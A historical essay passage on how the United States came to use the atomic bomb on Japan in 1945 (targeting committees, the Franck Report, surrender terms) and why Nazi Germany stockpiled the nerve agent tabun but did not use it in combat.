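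Military work also shaped civilian nuclear power. Ruttan traces the first large American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, directly to the navy's 1950 decision to develop a submarine reactor. The station was a *spin-off*, a military technology that passed into civil use. By the mid-1960s, reactors of this general family, which use ordinary water, were standard in the American industry. Ruttan argues that nobody can understand the nuclear power industry apart from its military origins, which seems right at least for the United States.

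### Would peace have put power first?

The best evidence that the power station might have preceded the bomb comes from Paris. The British physicist Patrick Blackett thought Joliot's team led the world in 1939 and would almost certainly have built the first reactor if Germany had not invaded France. The team already had a uranium supplier and was looking for industrial partners. Ord adds that all five major powers began work on reactors before they knew reactors could make bomb material, partly to study fission and partly as a possible source of power.

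Physics Today is right to call Blackett's judgement speculative. The 1939 patents contain nothing like a diagram of a working reactor. When the French claim reached an American court in 1959, the judges ruled that the description was not detailed enough to teach a skilled person how to build one. Wellerstein thinks this was a little unfair, because the judges were comparing a twenty-year-old idea with reactors that had since been built.

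France's postwar work is perhaps a better guide. The French atomic energy commission began work in January 1946, almost from scratch by Joliot's account, and started its first reactor, ZOÉ, on 15 December 1948. The reactor made isotopes for biology and helped to train technicians. But its builders had the published American report of 1945 and colleagues who had worked on reactors in Canada, so a team in a peaceful 1940s would probably have needed longer. ZOÉ, whose name stands partly for "zero power", was also far from being a power station.

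In peacetime, a small reactor would quite likely have come before the bomb, because it costs far less than a bomb programme and scientists wanted one for research. The first application of fission would then probably have been civil, producing isotopes for medicine and biology. A power station before the bomb is much less certain. Even with generous state support, nearly 12 years passed between the Chicago experiment and Obninsk, and without that support, cheap coal would have given companies little reason to hurry. Meanwhile, scientists in at least six countries had seen that a bomb was possible. Barak expects that without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have come several years later, and probably in several countries at about the same time.

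A "peacetime" alternative is also hard to define. Europe was rearming when Hahn published, so imagining away the war means imagining away much of the politics of the 1930s. That would change the science too, because part of the United States' scientific strength came from people Hitler had driven out of Europe.

France comes closest to a real example of nuclear power arriving before the bomb. Joliot, who led the scientific side of its programme, opposed nuclear weapons, and the government removed him in 1950, when it was beginning to consider a bomb. France produced its first nuclear electricity in 1956 and tested its first bomb in 1960, but that electricity came from a reactor at Marcoule whose main purpose was to make plutonium.

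## How the decision to use the atomic bomb was made

Germany surrendered in May 1945, so the danger that had led Frisch and Peierls to propose a bomb had passed before the bomb was ready. The United States used it on Japan three months later. The nearest thing to a presidential order is a directive of 25 July 1945, which President Harry Truman never signed. *Four Days in May* (Malloy 2009) finds no evidence that any senior American official considered whether to use the bomb. They discussed where, when and how to use it, and settled much of this in small steps over two years, sometimes without realizing they had made a decision.

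### Who could discuss policy

In October 1941 Vannevar Bush told President Roosevelt what Britain's MAUD Committee had found, and mentioned that British scientists also advised on how to use the weapon. Roosevelt did not want American scientists to do the same, and he reserved policy for a small group that included the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, the army's chief of staff, General George Marshall, and two science administrators, Bush and James Conant. Bush then told the atomic scientists not to consider, discuss or suggest policy. According to Ord, one of his aims was to silence the physicists Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton.

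With the scientists excluded, the small group was supposed to do the thinking, but it did very little. In June 1943 Bush tried and failed to get Roosevelt to discuss using the bomb against Japan. In September 1944 he and Conant could not interest Stimson in a demonstration without casualties. Ord calls excluding the scientists a large mistake, since much of the best thinking about atomic policy at the time came from them.

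Roosevelt could have changed the rule at any time, and he made an exception for the Danish physicist Niels Bohr. In 1944 Bohr urged him to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, hoping to prevent an arms race. By Ord's account, Bohr convinced Roosevelt, but the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, rejected the idea outright. That September Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in a signed note that the bomb "might, perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese". This left the question open, but neither government then began to consider it.

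### Japan as the target, 1943

The first high-level American discussion of targets took place on 5 May 1943, in the committee that oversaw the Manhattan Project. *The Rules of Civilized Warfare* (Malloy, 2007) reconstructs it from the notes of General Leslie Groves, who ran the project. The members preferred Japan to Germany because the Germans could learn more from the weapon, as they were thought to have their own bomb programme. They favoured the Japanese fleet at Truk, a naval base in the Pacific. One general suggested Tokyo, but others said the bomb should be used where, if it failed to explode, it would land in water too deep for easy salvage.

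The committee assumed that the United States would use the bomb once it had one. Nobody seems to have mentioned civilians. Frisch and Peierls had warned in 1940 that radioactive material carried on the wind would probably kill many of them, and that this might make the bomb unsuitable for Britain to use. The choice of Truk was tentative, and Roosevelt or Stimson could easily have overruled it, but Japan remained the target. Malloy found only one later wartime document that considers using the bomb on Germany, a 1943 memo about retaliating for a radioactive attack.

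The defeat of Germany did not disrupt any plan for using the bomb. In November 1944, an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, left the project around that time because he no longer thought it was justified. He seems to have been the only scientist who resigned for that reason. Forty years later, he wrote that most of his colleagues had stayed out of scientific curiosity, while others had hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan or had feared for their careers. Rotblat's departure did not delay the bomb, although a mass resignation would have.

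### From a naval base to a city

Between 1943 and 1944 the intended target changed from a fleet to a city, mainly because of engineering choices at Los Alamos. Captain William Parsons, the naval officer in charge of turning the physics into a usable weapon, had his staff working on as many as five designs, including underwater bombs for attacking ships. The physicists calculated that an explosion in the air would do negligible damage to ships, while one in deep water might damage them up to two miles away. But the underwater bomb was harder to design. In December 1943 Oppenheimer asked Parsons to postpone it, and Parsons agreed after some resistance.

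The bomb would explode high above the ground, and its blast would flatten houses and light factories over a wide area but do little to bunkers or warships. The aircraft had to fly at about 30,000 feet to survive the explosion, and from that height a crew could find a city much more reliably than a single factory. In May 1944 Parsons reported to Groves that the plan was to damage beyond repair as many "dwellings and factories" as possible.

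Malloy finds no conspiracy in this. The engineers were building the design they could finish soonest, as their superiors had asked. Groves knew about the work, and Conant heard damage estimates during visits that summer. Stimson and Marshall could have insisted on a weapon for military targets, but they either didn't understand what the design meant or thought they could return to the question later.

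Many historians see the atomic bombing of cities as a continuation of earlier firebombing, such as the March 1945 raid in which American aircraft burned much of Tokyo and killed as many as 100,000 people. Malloy objects, correctly, that the design choices came a year before that raid. He accepts, though, that the firebombing made it easier for officials to approve the atomic bombing plan.

### The two committees of spring 1945

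Truman became president on 12 April 1945, when Roosevelt died. As vice-president he had known nothing about the Manhattan Project, and he received his first full briefing on 25 April. Two days later the Target Committee, a group of air force officers and Manhattan Project scientists, held its first meeting.

The Target Committee wanted a large urban area, at least three miles across, that earlier raids had not already destroyed. Tokyo ranked low because it was mostly burned out. On 28 May the members chose Kyoto, Hiroshima and Niigata. They agreed to aim for the centre of each city and ignore its industrial areas, which were small, scattered and mostly on the outskirts. They had discussed the psychological effect on Japan, but mainly to decide which city to attack. They liked Kyoto partly because they thought its educated inhabitants would better understand the weapon's significance.

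Stimson and Marshall had not seen these recommendations when they discussed the bomb on 29 May. Marshall proposed using it first on a purely military target, such as a large naval base. If that failed, the United States should name several manufacturing areas, warn people to leave them, and then destroy one of the areas. The next morning Stimson summoned Groves and asked for the committee's report. Groves tried to put him off by saying that Marshall should see it first. By Groves's account, Stimson replied that on this matter he was "the kingpin". Stimson and Marshall rejected all three targets, and Kyoto in particular.

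Stimson chaired the Interim Committee's meeting on 31 May, which no expert on Japan attended. Truman had approved this group of senior civilians to advise on postwar atomic energy, and it had no instructions to choose targets. Its members included Bush, Conant and James Byrnes, Truman's personal representative and soon his secretary of state. A scientific panel of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton also attended. Among them were the two physicists whom Bush had wanted to silence in 1941.

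Over lunch, the group talked informally about demonstrating the bomb without attacking anyone. Lawrence recalled that Oppenheimer and Groves insisted that only an attack on real buildings would be enough. In the afternoon, Stimson said they could not concentrate on a civilian area, but the bomb should make a profound impression on as many inhabitants as possible. Conant then suggested targeting a vital war plant that employed many workers and was "closely surrounded by workers' houses". Stimson agreed. The group also decided against a warning, and the next day the committee confirmed these points as its formal advice.

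Marshall might have objected, but he had left at lunchtime. Even the historian Robert Newman, who defends the bombings, accepts that the result might have been different if Marshall had stayed. Stimson could have insisted on a military target, and the minutes do not record why he gave way. Malloy suggests that Conant's wording let Stimson believe he was approving an attack on a factory. Groves knew that the Target Committee had rejected factories as aiming points, but he apparently did not correct Stimson.

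When Stimson reported to Truman on 6 June, he said he wanted to restrain the ordinary bombing of Japanese cities. He did not want the United States to get a reputation for "outdoing Hitler in atrocities", and he feared that the air force might leave no undamaged city on which to demonstrate the new weapon's strength. Truman laughed and said he understood. He could have rejected the committee's advice at that meeting or at any time in the next two months.

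### Objections from the scientists

The strongest opposition came from the project's laboratory at the University of Chicago, where much of the work was already finished. In June 1945 a committee there under James Franck, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, wrote the Franck Report. The report opposed a surprise attack on Japan and recommended demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. The committee was mainly concerned with what would happen after the war. It expected that, without international control, an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the United States revealed the bomb. It thought other countries would be less likely to agree to such control if the United States had just used the bomb without warning.

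Compton sent the report to Stimson on 12 June and urged him to study it, but he also raised doubts about it. One was that the committee had not considered the lives a quick victory might save.

The Interim Committee asked its scientific panel whether a non-lethal demonstration could persuade Japan to surrender. The panel's four physicists replied on 16 June that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. They also said they had no special competence in political or military problems. Malloy describes the panel as badly divided, with Lawrence apparently still arguing for a demonstration. None of the four submitted a dissent, although any of them could have.

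Ord thinks the government should have asked the scientists for written advice without promising to follow it. In this episode it did something fairly close to that, and the scientists it consulted endorsed military use. Consulting more scientists might have produced different advice. On 12 July the head of the Chicago laboratory, Farrington Daniels, polled 150 of its scientists on five options.

| Option | Votes | Share |
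|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most effective military way to bring a prompt surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Make no military use of the bomb, but demonstrate it publicly | 16 | 11% |
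| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

About 83 per cent of the Chicago scientists polled chose some kind of demonstration, but only 13 per cent ruled out using the bomb on Japan altogether. The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", could mean an explosion over an empty bay or an attack on a naval base. Compton said that he also preferred this option, although he had signed the panel's advice in favour of military use. The poll shows that most of the scientists wanted Japan to have a further chance to surrender before the full use of the bomb, but not that they opposed attacking Japan.

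On 17 July Leo Szilard completed a petition to Truman, which about 70 project scientists signed. They asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the surrender terms in detail and refused them, and to weigh the danger of an arms race before deciding. Compton passed the petition to Groves's office a week later, but Groves did not send it to Stimson's office until 1 August. Truman, who was at the Potsdam conference, never saw it. According to Ord, the petition's main result was that Groves took action against Szilard and dismissed many of the signatories.

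At least one senior official shared some of these doubts. Ralph Bard, under secretary of the navy and a member of the Interim Committee, wrote in a memorandum on 27 June that Japan should receive a preliminary warning. The memorandum reached Stimson but did not change the plan.

### The case for a demonstration

A demonstration would have given Japan's leaders a chance to surrender before the bomb killed anyone. If they had refused, the United States could still have attacked, and could more credibly have said that it had tried an alternative first. The Franck committee's point about international control holds whether or not a demonstration would have led Japan to surrender. The scientific panel did not really answer that point, because it considered only whether a demonstration would end the war.

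Parsons had set out the main objection to a desert demonstration in September 1944. He predicted that observers would feel "intense disappointment" because they would see no ruined city. The first test, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, gives some reason to doubt this. Stimson's aide sent him an elated message about a flash visible 250 miles away, and Truman called it the most terrible bomb in history in his diary. But they already knew about the project and wanted it to work. Japanese generals looking for reasons to continue the war might have been harder to impress.

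Several officials feared that the bomb might fail in a demonstration. This worry was serious in June, when nobody had tested the plutonium design. The successful test on 16 July made it much weaker, but the Interim Committee never reconsidered a demonstration.

A demonstration would also have used one of the two bombs the United States had ready in early August. On 10 August Groves expected another to be ready in about a week, so a demonstration would have delayed any second attack by roughly that long. The delay would have mattered, because people were dying every day in the fighting across Asia, but it would hardly have ruled out a demonstration. Inviting observers to the July test would have required no extra bomb, though a failure would then have been very public.

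Byrnes also warned that Japan might move Allied prisoners into an area named in advance. The planners' later conduct suggests that this concern was probably not decisive. On 31 July General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the strategic air forces in the Pacific, reported evidence of prisoner-of-war camps in every target city except Hiroshima. Groves told him to keep the same targets but said he could attack Hiroshima first. But about a dozen captured American airmen were in Hiroshima, and they died as a result of the bombing.

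The best evidence that a demonstration would have failed is the Japanese cabinet's response to Hiroshima. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005), a collection of declassified documents, includes records of the cabinet's first discussions after the bombing. The foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, argued that Japan should now surrender, but he could not persuade the cabinet, and the army wanted to wait until it knew what had happened. If the destruction of a city did not bring an immediate surrender, an explosion in a desert probably would not have either.

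The panel was probably right that a demonstration alone would not have ended the war, but that was a demanding standard for a step that would have meant a delay of about a week. Another option was Marshall's plan to bomb a naval base first and then warn civilians, which the Interim Committee seems never to have examined in his presence. Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave an argument for combat use in early July. He thought it might show people how terrible the bomb was and so make nuclear peace more likely. Most of the atomic scientists instead expected it to set a precedent for further use. Ord thinks that both effects are real and that it is unclear which is stronger.

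### Surrender terms

Officials could also have tried to end the war by changing what they demanded from Japan. The United States demanded unconditional surrender, which many Japanese took to mean the end of the monarchy. On 28 May Joseph Grew, the acting secretary of state and a former ambassador to Tokyo, asked Truman to promise that Japan could keep the monarchy. Truman seemed sympathetic and told him to consult the military leaders. At their meeting the next day, Stimson agreed with Grew in principle but said the time was wrong. He could not explain why, because some of those present did not know about the bomb.

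Stimson expected to return to the question of surrender terms once the bomb was ready. As a result, the Interim Committee settled how to use the bomb two days later without knowing what terms the United States would accept. When Stimson argued at Potsdam for a promise about the emperor, Truman and Byrnes refused. The Allies' declaration of 26 July threatened "prompt and utter destruction" but mentioned neither the emperor's future nor a new weapon.

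The Allied demand for unconditional surrender was a deliberate policy, although Ord writes that "unconditional" entered the terms through a verbal mistake by Roosevelt in January 1943, which Churchill felt obliged to repeat. Roosevelt did later say that the phrase had just popped into his mind at the Casablanca press conference, but records from the time contradict him. More than two weeks earlier, at a White House meeting on 7 January, he told his military chiefs that unconditional surrender would be the only terms, according to the minutes. Churchill consulted his cabinet about the phrase several days before the press conference, and it also appeared in the notes Roosevelt had prepared. Churchill may well have been surprised by the timing of the announcement.

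Ord also argues that only this unreasonable demand made an invasion seem necessary. That argument does not depend on the slip of the tongue, and part of it is sound, because the Allies had already let Italy negotiate. But it is doubtful that a promise about the emperor would have been enough. The historian Herbert Bix thinks Japan's leaders would probably not have surrendered even with one. Japan's diplomatic cables, which American codebreakers were reading, show that in late July Togo was still rejecting unconditional surrender and his government could not agree on any terms of its own.

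### Kyoto and the order of 25 July

Groves kept pressing for Kyoto, a city of more than a million people, as a target. On 21 July Stimson, who was at Potsdam, received a request to restore it as the first choice. He refused, and Truman supported him on 24 July. Stimson had visited Kyoto in the 1920s and knew its importance to Japanese culture. He also told Truman that destroying it might leave the Japanese so bitter that they would side with the Soviet Union after the war.

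The sparing of Kyoto shows how much one determined official could change. Stimson insisted on it, overruling the general in charge of the project and the committee of experts. He never insisted in the same way that the bomb should not be used on any city.

The air force commanders apparently did not want to be responsible for the first atomic attack without written authority, so Groves drafted an order and Stimson approved it at Potsdam. General Thomas Handy, standing in for Marshall in Washington, signed it on 25 July and addressed it to Spaatz. Spaatz was to drop the first bomb on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August. As more bombs became ready, he was to drop them on these cities too. Truman almost certainly discussed the order beforehand and could have stopped it. Because it also covered all later bombs, nobody needed his approval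 to bomb Nagasaki.

The crews chose their own aiming points. At Hiroshima they picked a T-shaped bridge in the city centre because it was easy to recognise from the air. The bomb killed at least 70,000 people at once, while the main war plants on the edge of the city were largely undamaged. Three days later smoke hid the arsenal at Kokura, so the second crew flew on to Nagasaki. They had planned to aim at a residential district, but cloud forced a late change and the bomb fell between two war plants, killing at least 35,000. This accident made Nagasaki a closer match to Conant's description of the target than Hiroshima was.

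### What historians disagree about

The best-known explanation is that Truman used the bomb to avoid an invasion, but the record gives little support to the idea that he was choosing between the two. Stimson made the case for this explanation in a 1947 magazine article, which McGeorge Bundy, later a presidential adviser, had put together from several people's drafts. Truman and his advisers certainly wanted to end the war quickly. American troops were due to land on Kyushu on 1 November, casualties on Okinawa that spring had been extremely heavy, and intercepted messages showed Japan moving large forces to Kyushu. But the Interim Committee gave its advice on 1 June, more than two weeks before Truman reviewed the invasion plans with his military chiefs, and the first landing was still about three months away when the bombs fell. Historians also dispute later claims that an invasion would have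 caused up to a million casualties, a figure that may have been well above the wartime estimates.

A rival explanation is that Truman used the bomb mainly to influence the Soviet Union. Patrick Blackett proposed this in 1948, and the historian Gar Alperovitz developed it in 1965. There is good evidence that American leaders thought about the bomb this way. In May 1945 Stimson called it a "master card" in diplomacy, and Truman told a former ambassador that he wanted to delay his meeting with Stalin until after the first test. Truman and Byrnes also hoped that Japan might surrender before the Soviet Union joined the war against it.

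This evidence explains the hurry to use the bomb better than it explains the decision to use it. American planners had chosen Japan as the target in 1943, when the Soviet Union was an ally they badly needed. Some historians also deny that the test had anything to do with the date of the Potsdam conference. The advantage over Stalin seems most likely to have been a bonus that made Truman and Byrnes less interested in slower alternatives.

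Malloy places more emphasis on commitments made before the question reached Truman. By then, engineers had built a weapon suited to cities, planners had selected the cities, and the government had spent about two billion dollars. Byrnes told Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for the money. The historian Robert Norris similarly describes Truman's decision as one not to override existing plans. Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin argue instead that Truman made a real decision between different forms of diplomacy and war.

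The momentum account explains the sequence of events best, though it can make the bomb's use seem more inevitable than it was. It is also closest to Ellul's view that people use whatever becomes available. But much of the momentum came from choices that officials could have made differently, such as secrecy, the postponement of the underwater bomb and Stimson's delay over surrender terms. When Stimson objected to bombing Kyoto, for example, it was removed from the target list.

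Alex Wellerstein argues in *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025) that Truman misunderstood what he had approved. In his account, the discussion of Kyoto left Truman believing that he had chosen a military base over a city. Truman's diary entry for 25 July supports this. He wrote that he had told Stimson to aim at soldiers and sailors, not women and children, and that the target would be "a purely military one". On 9 August he publicly called Hiroshima a military base.

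Some evidence also weighs against Wellerstein's reading. On 6 June Stimson had presented the Interim Committee's recommendations to Truman, and Stimson's worry about finding an undamaged background for the bomb makes little sense if the target was an isolated base. Malloy thinks Truman deceived himself, helped by target reports that stressed each city's military industry. Burr notes that Barton Bernstein and Richard Frank leave open whether Truman deceived himself or did not understand the bomb's power. No full record survives of his conversations at Potsdam about targets, so it is hard to tell whether he misunderstood or did not want to know.

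Truman's behaviour after Nagasaki fits either account. On 10 August, when Groves reported that the next bomb would soon be ready, Marshall replied that nobody was to drop it on Japan without the president's express authority. Truman told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible, and that he did not like killing "all those kids". Japan had offered that day to surrender if the emperor could stay, which also gave Truman a diplomatic reason to wait. The halt shows that the president could stop the bombing when he chose to. Japan surrendered five days later, before the third bomb was ready, so we can't know how long he would have held back if the war had continued.

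## German nerve agents: stockpiled in the Second World War and not used

During the Second World War, Germany made the poison gas tabun for two and a half years and loaded it into bombs and shells, but never used it in combat, even when it was losing the war. Tabun was the first *nerve agent*, a poison that disables an enzyme the nerves need and soon stops the victim breathing. This is probably the best single counterexample to Ellul's claim that states necessarily use whatever weapons they have.

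### From insecticide to stockpile

In 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, was looking for an insecticide that would help Germany grow more food. According to the Science History Institute's *Know Your World War I Chemical Weapons*, a few drops of one new compound nearly poisoned him and his colleagues. Their pupils shrank to pinpoints and they became short of breath. The company decided that the compound would suit the army better than farmers and passed it to military researchers. By 1943 German scientists had also developed sarin, which was six times as potent.

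The state built a factory at Dyhernfurth, in what is now Poland, and produced tabun there from 1942. Concentration camp prisoners did some of the most dangerous work without proper protection, and hundreds died of exhaustion, hunger and poisoning. The Science History Institute also reports that the Nazis tested nerve agents on 20 of the prisoners, but *Chemical Weapons Research on Soldiers and Concentration Camp Inmates in Nazi Germany* (Schmaltz, 2017) found no sources confirming such experiments at Dyhernfurth.

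The factory made almost 12,000 metric tons of tabun, roughly 70 to 80 times the weight of the chlorine released at Ypres. About 10,000 tons went into aircraft bombs and 2,000 into artillery shells. HistoryNet's *Merciful Lie?* gives a lower figure, 7,000 tons of filled bombs and shells, but even that would have been enough for many large attacks.

### The meeting of 15 May 1943

Germany's defeat at Stalingrad in early 1943 made some of Hitler's followers more interested in gas. On 15 May Hitler discussed it at his headquarters in East Prussia with officers of the General Staff, the armaments minister Albert Speer, and Otto Ambros, an IG Farben director who headed the official committee on chemical warfare. The main account of the meeting is Ambros's testimony at Nuremberg, in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VII*.

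Ambros showed Hitler a table of the General Staff's gas requirements, current production and stocks. Hitler was disappointed that, for most types of gas, Germany had less than half of what the General Staff required. When he asked what the other side was doing, Ambros replied that countries with plenty of ethylene, a raw material for mustard gas, could perhaps make more of the gas than Germany. Hitler accepted this but said that in tabun "we have a monopoly in Germany". Ambros answered that he had good reason to think tabun was known abroad, because a publication of 1902 had described it and sarin had appeared in patents. According to the next page of the transcript, on the history website PHDN, he also warned that other countries would soon copy these gases and make far more of them.

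In fact the Allies had no nerve agents. Four days before the meeting, they had captured a German chemist in Tunisia who described a colourless, almost odourless gas that could kill in under 15 minutes. His interrogators believed him and sent a ten-page report to British military intelligence. Officials there doubted the story and did nothing.

Frank Dinan, an American chemistry professor, thinks Ambros misled Hitler on purpose. HistoryNet reports that Dinan searched the chemical literature from 1896 to 1912 and found no mention of tabun. He also argues that Ambros, as a member of the company's board, must have known that its patent was secret. This is plausible, but the evidence that Ambros was wrong is stronger than the evidence that he lied. German military intelligence was also unsure whether the Allies had nerve agents, because British scientists had done some of the underlying research.

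Ambros had good reason to present himself as the man who talked Hitler out of using gas. He was on trial with other IG Farben managers, and his responsibilities had included the company's plant at Auschwitz. The story seems to have helped him, since a passage in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VIII* credits him with helping to dissuade Hitler. He was still sentenced to eight years over the company's use of slave labour. He also testified that IG Farben had refused on principle to make poison gas in its own plants, forcing the state to build new ones. Yet by December 1942 the company was responsible for an estimated 90 per cent of planned poison gas capacity.

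Speer is no better as a witness. HistoryNet credits the exchange about tabun to his memoirs, but the words match Ambros's testimony, so they are hardly independent confirmation. Famous Trials' *Cross-Examination of Albert Speer* records him saying in June 1946, while on trial for his life, that he had cut off gas production from November 1944 by withholding the necessary chemicals. The Harvard Law School transcript also contains his story of planning to kill Hitler by putting gas into the ventilation of his bunker. Both claims, like his memoirs, made him look like an opponent of the regime.

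Speer and Ambros both named the propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels, the labour leader Robert Ley and Hitler's secretary, Martin Bormann, as the advocates of gas. By the time of the trials Goebbels and Ley were dead and Bormann was missing, so none of them could reply. Historians cannot settle the question from documents either. Schmaltz explains that from the autumn of 1944 the army and the companies systematically destroyed their records on chemical weapons, and that officials gave the orders to do so only orally.

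### Fear of retaliation

Speer told the court that sensible army officers considered gas warfare "utterly insane" because the Allies controlled the air and German cities had no protection against gas. The Allies encouraged the fear of retaliation. In June 1943, a few weeks after Hitler's meeting, President Roosevelt promised "the fullest possible retaliation" for any Axis use of gas.

The Allies had no nerve agents, but they had plenty of older gases and enough bombers to drop them on cities, so Dinan's claim that they could not have retaliated in kind is too narrow. Jeffrey Legro's *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994) describes a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari in December 1943 that hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. The Allies had brought the bombs to Italy in case Germany started a gas war. So what Ambros told Hitler about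 mustard gas was probably true, and it may have been a better reason for caution than his mistaken claim about tabun.

The Axis powers did use gas on enemies that could not retaliate in kind. Italy used it in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used it in China. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024), a review of Marion Girard Dorsey's book on Allied gas policy, infers from this that the Axis was presumably deterred by enemies that had gas. Fear of retaliation also affected the Allies. In 1942 the British army preferred to ignore strong evidence of Japanese gas attacks in China, because a response might have led Japan to use gas in India.

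Fear of retaliation is a weaker explanation for why Germany did not use nerve agents in the last months of the war. By Speer's account, Hitler no longer cared whether Germany survived him, so a threat to German cities should not have restrained him. Speer also testified, in the Harvard Law School transcript, that Goebbels proposed in early 1945 to fight on without regard for international agreements. One of Goebbels's officials told Speer that Hitler had agreed but that the military leaders had prevented it. Speer was repeating hearsay and defending himself. If the story is true, the threat no longer restrained Hitler but still restrained the officers who would have had to carry out the order.

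Speer probably exaggerated when he said that nobody in military circles favoured gas. The Science History Institute says many senior officers urged Hitler to use nerve agents, and he came close to approving this after Stalingrad. The General Staff also asked for large quantities of gas, which shows that it took gas warfare seriously, though it may have wanted the gas mainly for retaliation.

### Shortages, delivery and horses

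Practical problems explain much of Germany's restraint early in the war. *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (Legro, 2000) points out that many of the newest agents were not ready for delivery in 1939. Germany was also short of raw materials, and it was winning without gas.

By 1944 these reasons were much weaker. Germany had thousands of tons of tabun in bombs and shells, and that summer half a million Allied troops crowded into a narrow beachhead in Normandy were an obvious target. Allied control of the air would have made it hard for German bombers to reach them, but artillery could have fired gas shells instead. Raw materials were still scarce. Speer testified that he asked Hitler in October 1944 to stop gas production, arguing that other industries needed the chemicals, and that Hitler told him to continue whatever happened.

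Some people suggest that the German army held back because it depended on horses. That dependence may have made commanders more cautious about starting a gas war on the battlefield, but it is unlikely to have been the main reason. Horses pulled much of the army's artillery and many of its supply wagons throughout the war, and they are harder to protect from gas than soldiers are. But armies also relied on horses in the First World War, and both sides used gas for more than three years.

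### The Geneva Protocol and Hitler's experience of gas

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but allowed states to develop, make and store them. Many countries signed with a reservation that let them use these weapons in retaliation if they were attacked with them. Between those countries, the Protocol worked mainly as a promise not to use gas first. Britain and Germany exchanged that promise again when the war began.

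The Protocol alone did not prevent gas attacks. Italy had signed it before attacking Ethiopia with mustard gas, and the League of Nations did not stop the attacks. Legro also compares gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians, all of which states regarded as illegitimate before the war. Britain and Germany had even reaffirmed legal limits on submarine attacks in 1936. The restrictions on submarines and bombing soon broke down, while those on gas held. The Protocol may still have helped, because its simple ban on any use of gas made it clear what would bring retaliation.

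A gas attack near Ypres temporarily blinded Hitler in October 1918, and he spent the rest of the First World War in hospital. Ambros said that in 1943 Hitler did not seem eager to use gas, which would fit a personal aversion. But *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas but Hitler Was Afraid to Use It*, on the website History.com, finds little or no solid evidence linking his injury to his later decisions.

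Moral aversion to poison gas explains very little of why Germany did not use its nerve agents. The Nazi regime murdered Jews, Sinti and Roma with hydrogen cyanide and carbon monoxide in extermination camps, and it also gassed disabled people. A government that did this had no general moral objection to gas, although these killings were not combat use and Schmaltz notes that both gases disperse too quickly to make good weapons in the open. In 1939 SS doctors also burned 31 prisoners at the Sachsenhausen camp with mustard gas to test treatments for soldiers.

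### What the armed forces preferred

Legro thinks the explanation is *organisational culture*, meaning an armed service's shared beliefs about the right way to fight. He argues that a service will look for reasons to use a weapon that fits those beliefs and to avoid one that does not.

Legro's best evidence comes from accidents. On the day Britain entered the war, a German submarine sank the passenger liner *Athenia*, against orders, and 112 people died. The German submarine service, which believed strongly in attacking trade, pressed for fewer restrictions, and within weeks Germany had largely abandoned them against British shipping. Accidents with gas had no such effect. In September 1939, Polish mustard gas mines at a bridge near Jaslo killed two German soldiers and injured 12 others. The German military assumed, correctly, that the Polish high command had not ordered the use of gas, and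 did not retaliate. At Bari, by Legro's account, the raid killed about 1,000 civilians as well as soldiers, many of them through contaminated water and air. The Allies tried to keep the gas secret and then repeated that they would not use it first.

Legro argues that gas suited neither side's plans. The German army wanted to break through quickly and surround the enemy, and gas equipment would have clogged its supply lines. Gas attacks also required central control, while German officers expected to make many decisions on the spot. The British army disliked interference from civilian chemists. In 1944 the Royal Air Force opposed replacing explosives and incendiaries with gas, because it trusted the weapons it already had.

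This explains why neither side used accidents as an excuse to start a gas war. It explains less convincingly why leaders never chose to start one deliberately. German doctrine favoured fast attacks, but by 1944 the army was mostly defending, and Legro notes that planners expected gas to slow a fast-moving enemy. A dislike of gas is also hard to separate from fear of the enemy's reply. *Preparing for Poison Warfare* (2017), a study of the British programme, argues that the Allies came closer to large-scale gas attacks than historians usually acknowledge, which suggests that military preferences were not a very secure barrier. They probably reinforced the fear of retaliation, but I doubt they would have prevented gas warfare without it.

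### The eastern front

The Soviet Union could not bomb German cities on nearly the scale that Britain and the United States could, so fear of Soviet retaliation is not enough to explain German restraint in the east. In early 1942 Stalin, fearing a German gas attack, asked Churchill for help. Churchill promised that Britain would treat a gas attack on the Soviet Union as grounds for using gas on Germany, and he announced this publicly that May. The promise alarmed the British chiefs of staff, who could not check whether a Soviet report of a gas attack was true, but it gave Germany a reason to avoid using gas in the east as well as the west.

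Speer's memoirs contain some evidence that Hitler considered using gas against the Soviets alone. Speer recalls that in autumn 1944 Hitler suggested gas might stop the Soviet advance, and speculated that the Western powers would accept this because they also wanted the advance stopped. Nobody at the meeting supported him, and he dropped the idea.

Churchill's promise cannot explain the first eleven months of the eastern war, when Germany was relying on rapid advances and had little or no tabun. Military preferences and practical problems explain that period better. The army depended on horses in the east too, where its supply lines were longest. The Geneva Protocol explains German restraint less well in the east than elsewhere, since Speer admitted in court that Germany applied the rules on prisoners of war less strictly to Soviet soldiers than to Western ones.

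### Iraq's use of tabun in the 1980s

Iraq used chemical weapons, including tabun, during its war with Iran from 1980 to 1988, almost half a century after Schrader's discovery. Historians usually call Iraq's use of tabun the first battlefield use of a nerve agent. The Science History Institute's timeline lists an earlier case during Egypt's intervention in Yemen from 1963 to 1967, but the Iraqi case is much better established because United Nations experts investigated and confirmed that Iraq had used chemical weapons.

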